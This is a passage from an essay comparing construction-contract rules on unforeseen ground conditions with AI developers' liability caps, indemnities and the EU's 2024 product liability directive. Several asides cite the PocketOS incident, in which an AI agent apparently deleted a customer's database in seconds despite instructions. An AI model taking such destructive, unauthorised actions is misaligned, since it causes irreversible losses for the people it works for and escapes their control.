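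The principle seems fair, because anyone who builds on a former rifle range and airfield should expect contaminated soil. The number is harder to believe, because the expert's forecast of what a bidder would have allowed for came within 2% of the amount that turned up. The boreholes had shown clean patches next to heavily contaminated ones, so several competent bidders working from them would probably have produced quite different figures. The expert was also estimating after the excavation. Any test based on what somebody would have thought years earlier is exposed to hindsight, since it is very hard to reconstruct an honest forecast once you know the answer. The Court of Appeal did note that Akenhead had treated the expert evidence critically and made his own assessment, and he may well have reached the same result with a less precise figure.

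OHL also damaged its own case. It had promised in its environmental plan to keep different kinds of waste apart, but it piled all the excavated soil together. Contaminated soil mixed with clean soil, and OHL sent all of it to landfill in Spain. The experts therefore struggled to work out how much contamination had been in the ground originally. Even under a more generous contract, OHL would have had trouble showing how much of the cost came from the site and how much from its own handling.

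Then OHL stopped work on the tunnel and asked for a redesign. According to Fieldfisher's *Onsite insights February briefing note*, the judge held that redesigning the works was unnecessary and unreasonable. The government served a notice in May 2011 requiring OHL to correct its failures, and later terminated the contract. By then the project was 730 days late, and the judge thought OHL deserved an extension of one day. Because OHL had treated its claim as a reason to stop, it lost the contract as well as the claim, whereas Metcalf had kept building and argued about the money afterwards.

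In a dispute between the contractor Obrascon Huarte Lain (OHL) and the government of Gibraltar, missed formalities did less damage than one might expect. Fenwick Elliott's *Obrascon Huarte Lain SA v Her Majesty's Attorney General for Gibraltar* quotes the clause that gave the contractor at most 28 days to notify a claim after becoming aware of its cause. CMS's *New judicial guidance as to the FIDIC suite of contracts* describes the judge's reading of the notice provisions as relatively broad and likely to please contractors. The government, for its part, mistakenly sent the termination letter to OHL's site office, although the contract specified the head office in Madrid. King & Spalding explain that the judge still held the letter valid because it had told OHL that the contract was over.

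The two cases are weak evidence that American courts protect contractors and English ones don't, because both the contracts and the facts were different. The federal test is whether the ground differed from what the contract indicated, while the FIDIC test is whether a competent bidder would have predicted it. Metcalf's engineers took five months to establish that the soil would swell, whereas OHL could have seen the rifle range on a plan. If OHL had signed the federal clause, either side might have won, since OHL could have pointed to the 10,000 cubic metres as an indication and the government could have pointed to everything else in the bid documents.

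### Information that nobody put in the contract

An owner may show bidders its borings but try to keep them out of the contract to avoid responsibility for them. The city of Columbia tried this in City of Columbia v. Paul N. Howard Co. (1983), which the National Academies discuss in their 2012 study of design-build projects. The boring logs were in an appendix that the city had expressly excluded from the contract documents. The federal appeals court accepted that the appendix was not part of the contract, but held that the logs were still "indicated" in the contract, so the contractor could compare the actual ground with them.

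This reading stretches the word "indicated", but it is sensible in practice, because an owner has little reason to give bidders its boring logs except to help them set a price. A bidder would still be unwise to count on it, since other courts have refused to consider any document that the contract did not specifically incorporate.

Courts also differ on how clear an indication has to be. One standard that the National Academies quote requires only enough to "impress or lull a reasonable bidder" into not expecting the bad ground. ASCE's *To win a differing site condition claim, don't make assumptions not inferable* (2026) describes a Federal Circuit ruling that sounds stricter, requiring "reasonably plain or positive indications". The contractor, Hamp's, was working on a canal for the Army Corps of Engineers and relied on ten boring logs, only two of which came from the west side. It argued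 that those two were essentially the same as the others. The article's title suggests that a contractor who fills the gaps between borings with its own assumptions cannot expect the owner to pay when they are wrong.

In December 2013 a tunnelling machine nicknamed Bertha stopped beneath Seattle, a few days after hitting a steel pipe about 20 centimetres wide. The pipe was the casing of a well that the tunnel's owner, Washington State's transport department, had installed in 2002 to study groundwater for the project. The contractor, Seattle Tunnel Partners, claimed that the pipe was a differing site condition and had damaged the machine. The state replied that it had disclosed the pipe to bidders, and blamed faults in the machine. Repairs took about two years. In December 2019 a jury awarded the state $57.2 million for the delay and gave the contractor nothing.

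An owner can therefore win even if it knew exactly what was in the ground. The contractor had to establish both that the state had not adequately disclosed the pipe and that the pipe, rather than a weakness in the machine, had caused the losses. Causation is easy to overlook when people argue about who knew what, but a clause that covers surprises covers only the costs those surprises caused, and a complicated machine can fail for several reasons at once.

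These cases give owners a reason to be wary of the information they give contractors. The National Academies cite a 1995 paper by Gould, who observed that extra exploration makes a Type II claim less likely but can make a Type I claim more likely, by "offering a larger target to an aggrieved contractor". Each additional boring log is another statement about the ground that could prove wrong. AI developers have a similar worry when they decide how many of their test results to publish.

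Hiding the information is a poor response, because bidders will charge for what they don't know. American tunnel builders instead recommended, in Gould's summary, that the owner put a changed-conditions clause in the contract, disclose all its geological data and interpretation, and drop the disclaimers. They also recommended that the winning bidder deposit its bidding papers with a third party, so that its original assumptions are on record. This would have partly solved the hindsight problem in Gibraltar. The papers would have shown how much contaminated soil OHL allowed for, though not how much an experienced contractor should have allowed for.

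The tunnellers also recommended a standing dispute review board, whose members follow the project from the start and can decide disagreements while work continues. The National Academies report that such a board costs an estimated 0.1% to 0.3% of the construction cost. On a $50 million job like Metcalf's, that would be $50,000 to $150,000, which seems small compared with the cost of a year-long dispute over the soil. By 1990, projects with these boards made up 70% of American tunnelling by cost.

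### Most surprises never become lawsuits

The National Academies' *NCHRP Synthesis 484* (2016) surveyed 55 American transport agencies about ground problems and their costs. Fifty-one replied, including 46 state departments, but only 11 answered any of the questions that asked for figures. Only seven could separate the cost of ground problems from other costs. The figures cover 2009 to 2013.

Across those agencies, ground conditions accounted for 5% of all claims, change orders and cost overruns by number and 7% by cost. This fits the guesses of most agencies that offered an estimate, with 30 of the 47 putting the share below 20%. Another 14 said between 20% and 40%, and three said more than 40%, perhaps because people remember a halted tunnel project better than many small changes to drainage and paving.

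Change orders made up most of the cost. Five agencies reported how many they issued each year because of the ground:

| Agency | Ground-related change orders a year | Annual cost | Share of all change-order spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Federal Lands | 5.6 | $1.0m | 4% |
| Georgia | 42 | $2.0m | 4% |
| Indiana | 125 | $10m | 17% |
| Maryland | 6.8 | $1.5m | 6% |
| Oregon | 49.2 | $2.2m | 4% |

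Georgia and Eastern Federal Lands, a federal road-building office, also reported their ground-related claims. Together they had one claim over the five years, compared with about 238 change orders for bad ground. In most cases, then, the contractor reported a problem and the agency changed the contract, which is how the clause is supposed to work. Judgments like Metcalf and Obrascon come from a tiny minority of cases that became unusually bitter, so they are a poor guide to how the clauses perform on an ordinary road project.

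(Massachusetts is a reminder that agencies differ. It reported nearly eight ground-related claims a year, costing $865,000, out of 75 claims of all kinds. The National Academies suggest that agencies may simply have different procedures for settling disagreements, so one agency's claim may be another's change order.)

Indiana accounts for about 60% of the ground-related spending in the table, and without it the ground-related share of change-order costs falls from about 8% to about 4%. Indiana's soil may be worse, or the state may be better at counting such changes, since it had studied its change orders closely for years. An earlier review of 300 of the state's largest contracts, which the National Academies summarise, found ground-related change orders on 84 of them.

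Record-keeping limits all these figures. Agencies often give each change order a single reason code, even when a bad drawing, a missed boring and a slow decision all contributed, so someone has to decide afterwards whether to record the ground as the sole cause. Anyone compiling comparable figures for AI failures will have the same difficulty with an incident like the PocketOS deletion, where a model, a product, a cloud service and a customer's backups all played a part.

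Ground problems take up a small share of an agency's construction budget but can add much more to the cost of a single project. The two agencies that reported every category spent 0.35% and 1.0% of their construction budgets on these problems. But Eastern Federal Lands' ground-related change orders came to nearly 7% of the cost of the projects that had them. That figure is an average, so some projects must have had higher percentages, but the National Academies did not collect figures for individual projects. An agency can easily absorb such costs across hundreds of projects, but a contractor with only three may not be able to.

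### Does more drilling pay for itself?

If ground surprises are expensive, owners might save money by investigating more before they ask for bids. The best-known American evidence is a 1984 study by the US National Committee on Tunneling Technology. It covered 87 major tunnel projects built over 20 years. For the 36 with usable data, the committee compared the amount of exploration with the ratio of the final cost to the engineer's estimate. According to the National Academies, the results were widely scattered, but the estimates became more reliable as exploration increased. Claims on the projects amounted to 12% of construction costs.

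The committee recommended drilling 1.5 feet of borehole for every foot of tunnel, which it expected to cost about 3% of the construction cost. For a two-kilometre tunnel, that means three kilometres of drilling, or a hundred 30-metre holes spaced 20 metres apart. If the tunnel cost $100 million to build, the owner would spend about $3 million on exploration, and claims at the average rate would come to $12 million.

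Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake because the committee measured how well engineers predicted the cost, and a better prediction does not by itself make a tunnel cheaper. If the drilling reveals rock, the contractor still has to remove it, and the owner pays for that work in the original price instead of in a later claim. The saving comes from acting on the warning, such as by moving the route, choosing a different machine or avoiding months of idle crews.

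In a 1994 British study, the engineering firms Mott MacDonald and Soil Mechanics examined 58 transport projects, three-quarters of which had run more than 10% over the contract price. About half of the overruns had geotechnical causes. According to the National Academies, owners had spent an average of 1% of the contract price on investigating the site. The extra work that the ground required cost 3%, and the resulting delay and disruption cost another 5%. Most of the 3% was unavoidable because the work had to be done anyway, but an adequate investigation could have prevented the 5%.

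On a £100 million project, those averages come to £1 million for investigation, £3 million for extra work and £5 million for disruption. Spending a second million on investigation would pay for itself if it cut the cost of disruption by a fifth. That seems achievable, but the averages don't show whether the second million would be as effective as the first.

The National Academies also reproduce a graph of the British projects in which the worst overruns shrink as spending on investigation rises. They call this "strong evidence" that investigation reduces risk, which seems too confident. Many projects that spent little on investigation had only small overruns, and a later author drew the line marking the worst cases. If only a few owners spent heavily, a very large overrun would also be less likely to appear among their projects, even if the drilling had no effect.

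Eighteen agencies in the 2016 survey had recently changed how they investigated sites, with mixed results. Two, Florida and Indiana, saw a noticeable fall in claims, change orders and overruns, and four saw a marginal one. Seven noticed no difference, and five could not yet tell. Eight other agencies had design rules that rewarded extra investigation. None reported fewer problems as a result, although some got more efficient designs. The National Academies concluded that agencies did better when they targeted a specific recurring problem than when they changed their practice generally.

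Even Indiana's success is hard to measure. Ground-related change orders fell from 1.3% of estimated construction costs in the earlier review, which began with data from 2003, to a little under 1% of construction spending from 2009 to 2013. But their share of the cost of all change orders rose from just over 10% to about 17%. The two periods also covered different sets of contracts.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of drilling. An owner that pays for more borings may also employ better engineers, write clearer contracts and answer contractors faster, and any of these could reduce overruns. But sensible owners also drill more where they expect bad ground, so the best-explored sites may have the most trouble, which would make drilling look less useful than it is.

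The quality of the people involved seems to matter a good deal. The National Academies describe Moorehouse and Millet's analysis of 37 engineering jobs that went wrong. More boreholes would not have fixed the two most common problems. The most common was that the client or contractor ignored a recommendation, and the second, in 15 of the cases, was that the engineer failed to disclose risks and uncertainties.

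### Do the clauses themselves save money?

The argument for the federal clause is that it lowers bids by more than it costs the owner in later payments. The 2016 survey cannot test this, because it recorded what agencies paid for surprises and not what bidders would have charged to take the risk. It also allows very little comparison between clauses, because federal rules require this one on most federally funded highway jobs and the surveyed agencies were largely using it. None of the agencies mentioned geotechnical baseline reports among the documents they gave bidders, so the survey cannot show whether those reports work either.

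Design-build projects, in which the same firm designs and builds the road, come closest to a natural comparison. Federal rules make the clause optional for them, and agencies often move some of the ground risk to the builder. When the National Academies asked whether the choice of delivery method affected ground-related claims and overruns, 22 of 49 agencies saw no effect and 16 didn't know. Among the 11 that saw one, four said design-build led to more problems, four said fewer, and three didn't specify. Two agencies pointed out that owners collect less information about the ground for these projects, which would confound the comparison.

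A proper test would assign clauses to similar projects at random and compare both bids and final costs. None of these studies did that. An agency that builds hundreds of small bridges could probably run such an experiment, but a government contracting for a single big tunnel could not.

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) uses bids on California highway paving contracts to estimate how much changes to the plans cost beyond the changed work itself. These extra costs, which the paper calls adaptation costs, arise because changes disrupt crews and managers spend weeks haggling over the new price. A contractor that expects these costs will raise its bid, so the owner pays for them in advance. The paper estimates that they averaged between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid, or $750,000 to $1.4 million on a $10 million contract.

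That figure is large compared with the 2016 survey, in which change orders from all causes typically cost agencies 3% to 5% of their construction budgets. The two studies cover different places and measure different things, but if both are roughly right, owners may be paying more for the friction around changes than for the changes themselves. That would make the speed and predictability of an adjustment at least as important as which side formally bears the risk. It would also fit the Metcalf case, in which both sides spent a year arguing about soil that the contractor had reported within days.

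Nobody observes adaptation costs directly, so the study had to infer them from a model of how contractors bid. If the model omits another reason contractors bid high, the estimate will be too large. The contracts were also for paving, where most changes have little to do with hidden ground conditions. The study supports making changes cheaper to agree, but it did not compare different risk clauses, so it does not establish which clause would achieve this.

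## Who pays under AI contracts today?

Standard contracts for AI models have no equivalent of an equitable adjustment. If a model does something that neither side expected, the buyer gets no change in price and the developer has no duty to investigate. Developers usually agree to cover lawsuits over intellectual property, such as copyright claims, but they limit their liability for almost everything else to about a year's fees.

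In construction, the seller initially bore the cost of surprises. Thorn had sold his work for a fixed price, so he paid for the unforeseen problem himself. AI developers also sell at published prices, but their terms leave the cost of most unforeseen problems to the buyer, who knows less about the model than the developer does.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to two kinds of buyers: businesses that use its models themselves and deployers that build them into products for their own customers.

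OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set rules for particular products, while its Services Agreement contains the general terms. The warranty and buyer's indemnity described below come from the version of the agreement OpenAI issued in May 2025. A new version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms. The new version seems to keep the liability cap. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from it, and according to an automated ConductAtlas summary, a buyer can still recover no more than the past year's payments.

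Google Cloud has special terms for AI services on top of its general ones. For the general terms, the table relies on automated summaries by ConductAtlas.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | The service matches its documentation (2025 version) | None |
| Lawsuits the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
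| Cap on most other claims | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Payments in the past 12 months | Based on fees paid in the past 12 months |
| Lawsuits the buyer covers | Those related to its inputs or data, or to forbidden uses | Those related to its applications, content or misuse (2025 version) | Those arising from its data, applications or breaches of the usage policy |

Anthropic sells its service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or error-free. The buyer has to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should check it first. A deployer that wanted compensation for a deleted database would therefore have trouble identifying a promise that Anthropic broke.

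OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives the buyer slightly stronger grounds for a claim. Its promise to match the documentation resembles the Type I test in the federal construction clause, because both compare what happened with what the seller wrote beforehand. If the documentation said that an agent asks before deleting files, and the agent deleted them without asking, the buyer would have a claim. But a disastrous deletion might match the documentation if it said only that the agent can manage files. Even when the buyer has a good claim under this promise, the cap limits how much they can recover.

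Buyers get even less protection for beta services, which are early versions that OpenAI releases for testing. OpenAI accepts no liability for these services and excludes them from its indemnities. Buyers would most want protection here, because the newest features are probably the most likely to behave unexpectedly.

### Copyright claims get far better cover than accidents

Suppose a business has paid Anthropic $1,000 over the past year. A publisher sues the business because the model reproduced its books, and wins $10 million. Unless an exception to its indemnity applies, Anthropic pays the whole judgment, because its liability cap does not limit indemnities. If the model deletes data worth $10 million to the business, Anthropic owes at most $1,000, and probably nothing, because its terms exclude lost data and lost profits.

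There are decent reasons to treat copyright differently. The developer chose the training data, and the buyer cannot inspect it. The legal claim also looks much the same whichever buyer a publisher sues, so the developer can defend every buyer with the same lawyers and arguments.

But the first of these reasons applies to an agent's behaviour too. Anthropic chose how to train Opus 4.6, and PocketOS could not examine that training. The difference is that the damage from a bad action depends heavily on what the buyer has connected to the model. This is a good argument for making the buyer bear some of the loss, but a weak one for making it bear nearly all.

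Even the copyright indemnities have gaps for deployers. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service with technology it did not supply, and OpenAI has a similar exception. A deployer's product always combines the two, so a developer could argue that the deployer's own software contributed to the infringement.

OpenAI's indemnity for outputs also has conditions. It does not apply if the buyer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features, and Google Cloud's has a similar condition. These conditions seem sensible because they reward buyers for using precautions the developer has already built. A developer could cover accidents in the same way, paying for an unexpected deletion only if the buyer had left the approval step on.

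### Who answers for an agent?

Google Cloud makes the buyer "solely responsible" for the actions and tasks that an AI agent performs. The buyer is also responsible for deciding whether the agent suits the job, giving it access to data and systems, and supervising it when it works on live systems. Google Cloud's first terms for agents date from April 2025, according to a log the company keeps.

OpenAI has a similar policy for Dots, its personal agents, and for related features. Users are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for providing enough oversight. They have to watch for mistaken purchases and raise them with the bank or payment provider.

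Much of this is reasonable, because only the buyer knows which systems an agent can reach. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor could have known what the token at PocketOS gave access to. But the developers' terms also make the buyer responsible for what the agent does. On a plain reading, a buyer whose agent had narrow access and ignored clear instructions is as responsible as one who gave an agent access to every company system.

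The duty to supervise also has a practical limit. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, so supervision would have had to mean approving the command before it ran. But a buyer who approves every command loses much of the benefit of using an agent, so most buyers will approve some kinds of action in advance and accept the risk of choosing badly.

Google Cloud also excludes an agent's actions from "Generated Output", the term its copyright indemnity for outputs uses. The indemnity might apply if an agent wrote a slogan that copied someone else's. But if the agent found a photographer's pictures and published them on the buyer's website, Google Cloud could argue that this was an action and that the buyer has to defend the lawsuit alone.

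### A $500,000 loss, followed down the chain

Suppose a customer pays a deployer $60,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent causes the customer a $500,000 loss. The deployer has 50 such customers, so it collects $3 million a year, and it pays the developer $600,000 a year for the model. Each seller caps its liability at the past year's fees, like the caps in the developers' terms.

In the best case for the customer, the whole loss counts as direct damage and both sellers have broken a promise. The deployer pays its cap of $60,000, and the customer bears the other $440,000. The deployer then recovers its $60,000 from the developer, whose own cap is $600,000. The deployer's lower cap therefore limits what the developer pays as well.

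| What happens | Customers bear | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers broke a promise | $440,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Both broke a promise, but the deployer has only this customer and paid the developer $12,000 | $440,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Only the deployer broke a promise, because the developer sold the model "as is" | $440,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The whole loss is lost data and profits, which the deployer's terms exclude | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
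| The same fault hits all 50 customers, and both sellers broke a promise | $22 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |

The fourth row is probably the most realistic for an accident like the one at PocketOS, where the harm was missing data and a weekend of lost business. If the deployer copied Anthropic's exclusions into its own contract, the customer would recover nothing, however much it had paid in fees, because the size of a cap matters only for losses the contract doesn't exclude.

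In the last row, a fault in the model affects all 50 customers at once. Builders rarely have this problem, because a boulder under one site doesn't affect the others. The deployer then owes $3 million, its entire annual revenue, and can recover only $600,000 from the developer. It might well go bankrupt, and the customers would then bear even more than the $22 million in the table. The developer would give back at most what this deployer paid it that year.

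The caps also depend on how long the buyer has been a customer. Anthropic counts the fees the buyer paid in the previous 12 months, so a buyer paying $5,000 a month has a cap of $5,000 after the first month and $60,000 only after a year. The buyer therefore has the least protection early on, when it has little experience of how the system behaves.

For a small buyer, a liability cap can have the same effect as a complete exclusion. A company that spends $200 a month on a coding agent could recover at most $2,400 after a year of use. Anthropic's terms require private arbitration and bar class actions, so each buyer has to bring its own case, and few would hire a lawyer to recover $2,400.

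### The protection doesn't always reach the customer

A deployer may have better protection from the developer than it gives its own customers. In undated terms for its AI features, the software company IPsoft says it does not test or guarantee outputs, and it excludes copyright claims over them from the lawsuits it will cover. A developer's copyright indemnity might protect a deployer with terms like these, but it would not protect the customer who published the text. Anthropic's indemnity, for example, covers its direct buyer and the buyer's staff, but not the buyer's own customers.

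Some deployers bind their customers to the developer's terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts in which the customer agrees to the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. Those terms cap liability at the fees the buyer paid for Anthropic's services. The deployer's customer has paid Anthropic nothing, so on a literal reading the cap is zero. An arbitrator might reject that reading, but the customer would have to pay for an arbitration to find out.

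Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, while a deployer may have promised its customer fixed terms for three years. If the developer then narrows its indemnity, the deployer still owes its customer the protection it originally promised and has to cover the difference.

### What the buyer owes in return

The liability cap limits what the developer and the buyer can owe each other, but it does not apply to indemnities. The buyer's indemnity can be much broader than the developer's. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, OpenAI covers intellectual property claims, while the buyer covers any third-party claim related to its application.

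Return to the deployer with 50 customers, and suppose that it buys its model on those terms. An outsider whom the agent has harmed sues OpenAI and wins $500,000. On a literal reading, the deployer has to reimburse OpenAI for the full amount, even if the model was mostly at fault. If the same agent had cost a customer $500,000, the deployer's cap would have limited its bill to $60,000. A deployer that reads only the section on caps could badly underestimate its risk. (Whether the outsider could win such a case is a matter of law, which no contract between the two firms can settle.)

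Anthropic asks its buyers to cover less, namely claims related to their inputs or data, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. The scope of "related to" is uncertain. Every action by an agent begins with some input, so Anthropic could argue that almost any lawsuit over an agent is related to an input. A deployer would answer that this reading makes the rest of the clause pointless, and that Anthropic would have written "any claim" if it had meant that.

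ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended the indemnity that buyers give it to cover breaches involving AI agents, and barred buyers from using agents for high-risk activities. A hospital or power company that ignored the ban could therefore have to indemnify Google Cloud as well as bear its own loss.

### How common are these caps?

The available counts of liability clauses cover online businesses in general, including Netflix, rather than AI vendors specifically. ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap* finds liability caps on 284 of 352 platforms (81%), and ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* finds exclusions of indirect losses on 292 (83%).

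The classification also looks loose. ConductAtlas lists a notice that Netflix may sometimes be unavailable among the clauses comparable to the liability cap, but that notice does not limit liability. The true share of platforms with caps could therefore be much lower than 81%. At most, the counts are evidence that AI developers adopted a practice already common among other online businesses.

In their standard terms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud all cap their liability at an amount based on a year's fees. If a buyer who wants a leading model switched between them, the details would differ, but the buyer would still bear most of a large loss.

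### The case for the developers' terms

Developers have a serious argument for these limits. The same model may write a birthday poem for one buyer and change a live database for another, at the same price per word. The developer does not know how much the database is worth or whether it has a backup, and it cannot check each use. If it had to pay for every loss, it would have to set a price without knowing what losses to expect.

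In the example above, the developer earns $12,000 a year from each customer's use. If the chance of a $500,000 failure is one in a thousand each year, full cover costs the developer an average of $500 per customer a year, or about 4% of that revenue. Most customers would probably accept a price rise of that size. If the chance is one in 40, the average cost is $12,500, which is more than all the revenue. The chance may be close to one in a thousand for a careful customer with good backups and close to one in 40 for a careless one. If the developer charges them both the same price, the careful customer subsidises the careless one and has a reason to leave.

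Full cover might also make customers less careful. A company that expects somebody else to pay for deleted data has less reason to back it up. The developer would also have to argue about the value of the lost data using records that only the customer had.

Anthropic's terms describe the limits on liability as an "essential basis of the bargain", which implies that it would charge more or refuse to sell without them. That is plausible, but the phrase doesn't show how much more it would charge. A developer could show this by offering the same model at two prices, one with a low liability cap and one with a high cap.

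The argument is strongest for losses that depend on the customer's own systems. It is a much weaker defence of the terms when the developer knew about a dangerous defect and kept quiet, because the developer could have warned every customer without seeing their databases. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct, so a buyer who could prove deliberate concealment might recover its full loss. Anthropic's limits have no such exception. They cover negligence and even foreseeable damage, but only as far as the law permits, so a buyer would have to rely on the law for an exception like OpenAI's.

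### Large buyers have more room to negotiate

Developers also sell on terms other than those they publish. Google Cloud's standard online terms do not apply to buyers who have signed an offline agreement for the same account, and OpenAI has a separate enterprise agreement for US federal agencies. Anthropic allows individual changes to its terms if both sides sign them.

A separate agreement doesn't necessarily have a higher cap, but it gives the buyer a chance to ask for one. If negotiating costs each side $20,000 in legal fees, it makes sense for a $5 million contract but not for a $2,400 one. A large buyer can also threaten to take several million dollars of business to a competitor. Its engineers can show the developer how they limit the agent's access, which makes a higher cap less risky to grant.

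The standard liability cap rises with spending, so large buyers get more protection even without negotiating. A buyer that pays $5 million a year has a $5 million cap, while one that pays $2,400 a year has a $2,400 cap. The same agent could delete either company's only database, and the smaller company may be less able to survive the loss.

A large buyer's success may do little to help other buyers. Court rulings like Metcalf are public, so the next contractor can learn how the court interpreted the clause and price its bid accordingly. Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement require arbitration, where decisions are usually private, and negotiated contracts are usually confidential. AI buyers may therefore have hundreds of disputes over failed agents without building the kind of public record that contractors have had for a century.

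## Who pays under the law when an outsider is harmed?

An outsider has no contract with the developer, so the developer's liability cap does not bind them and the law determines what they can recover. From 9 December 2026, a person hurt by a defective AI product in the European Union will not have to prove that anybody was careless. In the United States, they will usually have to prove carelessness, and the firm can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Neither system offers much to a business whose only loss is financial.

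### The EU counts software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to replace their product liability laws, which are based on a 1985 directive. The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. They count software as a product, and the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the directive's publication. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

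Liability is strict, but only for defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, whether it can keep learning after it goes on sale, and how connected products might affect it. If a home assistant erased a family's photographs while tidying a folder, a court would probably call it defective, however carefully its makers had tested it. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in a million about mixing cleaning products is a harder case, because people may not be entitled to expect perfection.

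The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would often be hopeless with AI, because the firms hold the logs. The directive therefore lets a court order a firm to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible, and presume a defect if the firm refuses. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the firm proves otherwise.

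### Business losses are left out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes.

If the PocketOS deletion had happened in the EU, probably nobody would have had a claim under the new directive. PocketOS and the rental firms are companies, and the lost data was business data. A driver who arrived to find no car might have lost a holiday, but the directive covers such losses only when they result from an injury, damaged property or lost personal data. It would protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, but a shopkeeper whose orders are deleted by an AI agent has to rely on contracts or on other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

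The directive excludes property only if it is used "exclusively" for work, so a laptop that a freelancer works on at home is covered if the family also uses it. The rule on data omits the word "exclusively", so a firm could argue that it owes nothing for a folder of family photographs that the freelancer also uses professionally.

The old directive still applies to products on the market before 9 December. The transition could take a decade for cars or washing machines. AI firms replace their models so often that most AI products could come under the new rules much sooner, though courts will have to decide when an updated service becomes a new product.

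### The victim can collect everything from one firm

The directive covers both the developer and the deployer. The deployer is the manufacturer of the finished product, and so is any firm that puts its own name on another firm's product. The developer supplies a component, and is also liable if a defect in that component made the whole product defective. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. This could include a company that retrains a model for a new purpose. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

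When several firms are liable for the same damage, liability is joint and several, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. In a hypothetical case, a deployer sells a home-heating assistant built on a developer's model. The assistant shuts off the boiler one winter night, and a resident is hospitalised and loses €1 million. A court finds both firms liable and considers the developer 70% responsible.

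| | Resident receives | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays, with no cap between the firms | €1 million | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Deployer pays, and its contract caps the developer's liability at €100,000 | €1 million | €900,000 | €100,000 |
| Deployer is bankrupt, so the developer pays | €1 million | Nothing | €1 million |

The cap in the second row applies only between the firms, because no contract can limit what either owes the resident. The directive leaves recourse between the firms largely to national law. It expressly upholds a contract waiving recourse against a supplier of defective software only if the supplier is a small business, so whether a cap is enforceable for a developer the size of Anthropic or OpenAI depends on national law.

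In the third row, the developer, not the resident, bears the loss if the deployer goes bankrupt, so developers have a reason to ask whether the deployers they sell to have insurance.

The developer may still avoid liability, though, because a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the deployer's instructions. The developer would argue that every model of this kind occasionally issues a strange command, and that a sensible heating product would have a minimum temperature that no model could override. If the court agreed, the resident could collect only from the deployer, and joint liability would not help if the deployer had no money. I expect developers to make this argument in almost every case about an AI agent, because the deployer always decides what the agent can control.

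A stranger's part in the accident does not reduce the victim's compensation. If a hacker had exploited a flaw in the assistant, the firms would still owe the full €1 million. But a court can reduce the award if the victim was partly at fault.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. This development-risk defence is the part of the directive that matters most for unforeseen failures.

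The test is much harder to pass than the one in FIDIC's building contracts, which depends on what an experienced contractor could have foreseen. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the old directive. It held manufacturers to the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, whether or not they had that knowledge themselves. A developer could therefore lose the defence because of a published paper that none of its engineers had read.

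The cost of finding a defect doesn't seem to matter either. A developer might reasonably decide that running ten million test queries to catch a one-in-a-million failure isn't worth the cost, but the defect would still be discoverable, so under the directive's wording the developer would have to pay.

A harder case is a known danger that nobody can detect in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued under Britain's version of the old directive. Doctors had known that some blood was infected, but for part of the period no test could identify which bags. The English High Court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known.

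AI developers have published many warnings that their models sometimes take actions nobody asked for. If courts followed the blood case, those warnings could be enough to defeat the defence. A developer would reply that "AI sometimes misbehaves" is too vague to count as knowledge of a defect, and that this reading would leave AI firms with no defence at all. That objection is fair, and EU courts do not have to follow an English judge. Still, the defence looks most promising for a new kind of failure that no published research had described, and would be much harder to use for a new example of a familiar one.

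The new directive also narrows the defence over time. Under the 1985 rules, the defence depended on scientific knowledge when the product went into circulation. The new rules also count the period when the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the manufacturer can still send updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers probably cannot rely on what scientists knew at launch if they have since discovered the defect. It also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect first appeared in a later update, or that the product was safe until it needed an update the developer did not supply.

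Member states can refuse to allow the defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg refused it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. A state that wants to keep such a rule has to notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. States can also introduce new exceptions, but only for specific categories of product, and each exception must be proportionate and serve the public interest. They may then have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could probably remove the defence for AI in medical devices but would struggle to justify removing it for all software. If Luxembourg keeps its rule, a person hurt by an undiscoverable defect could be compensated there but not in Belgium, which has allowed the defence.

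### Why American claims turn on foreseeability

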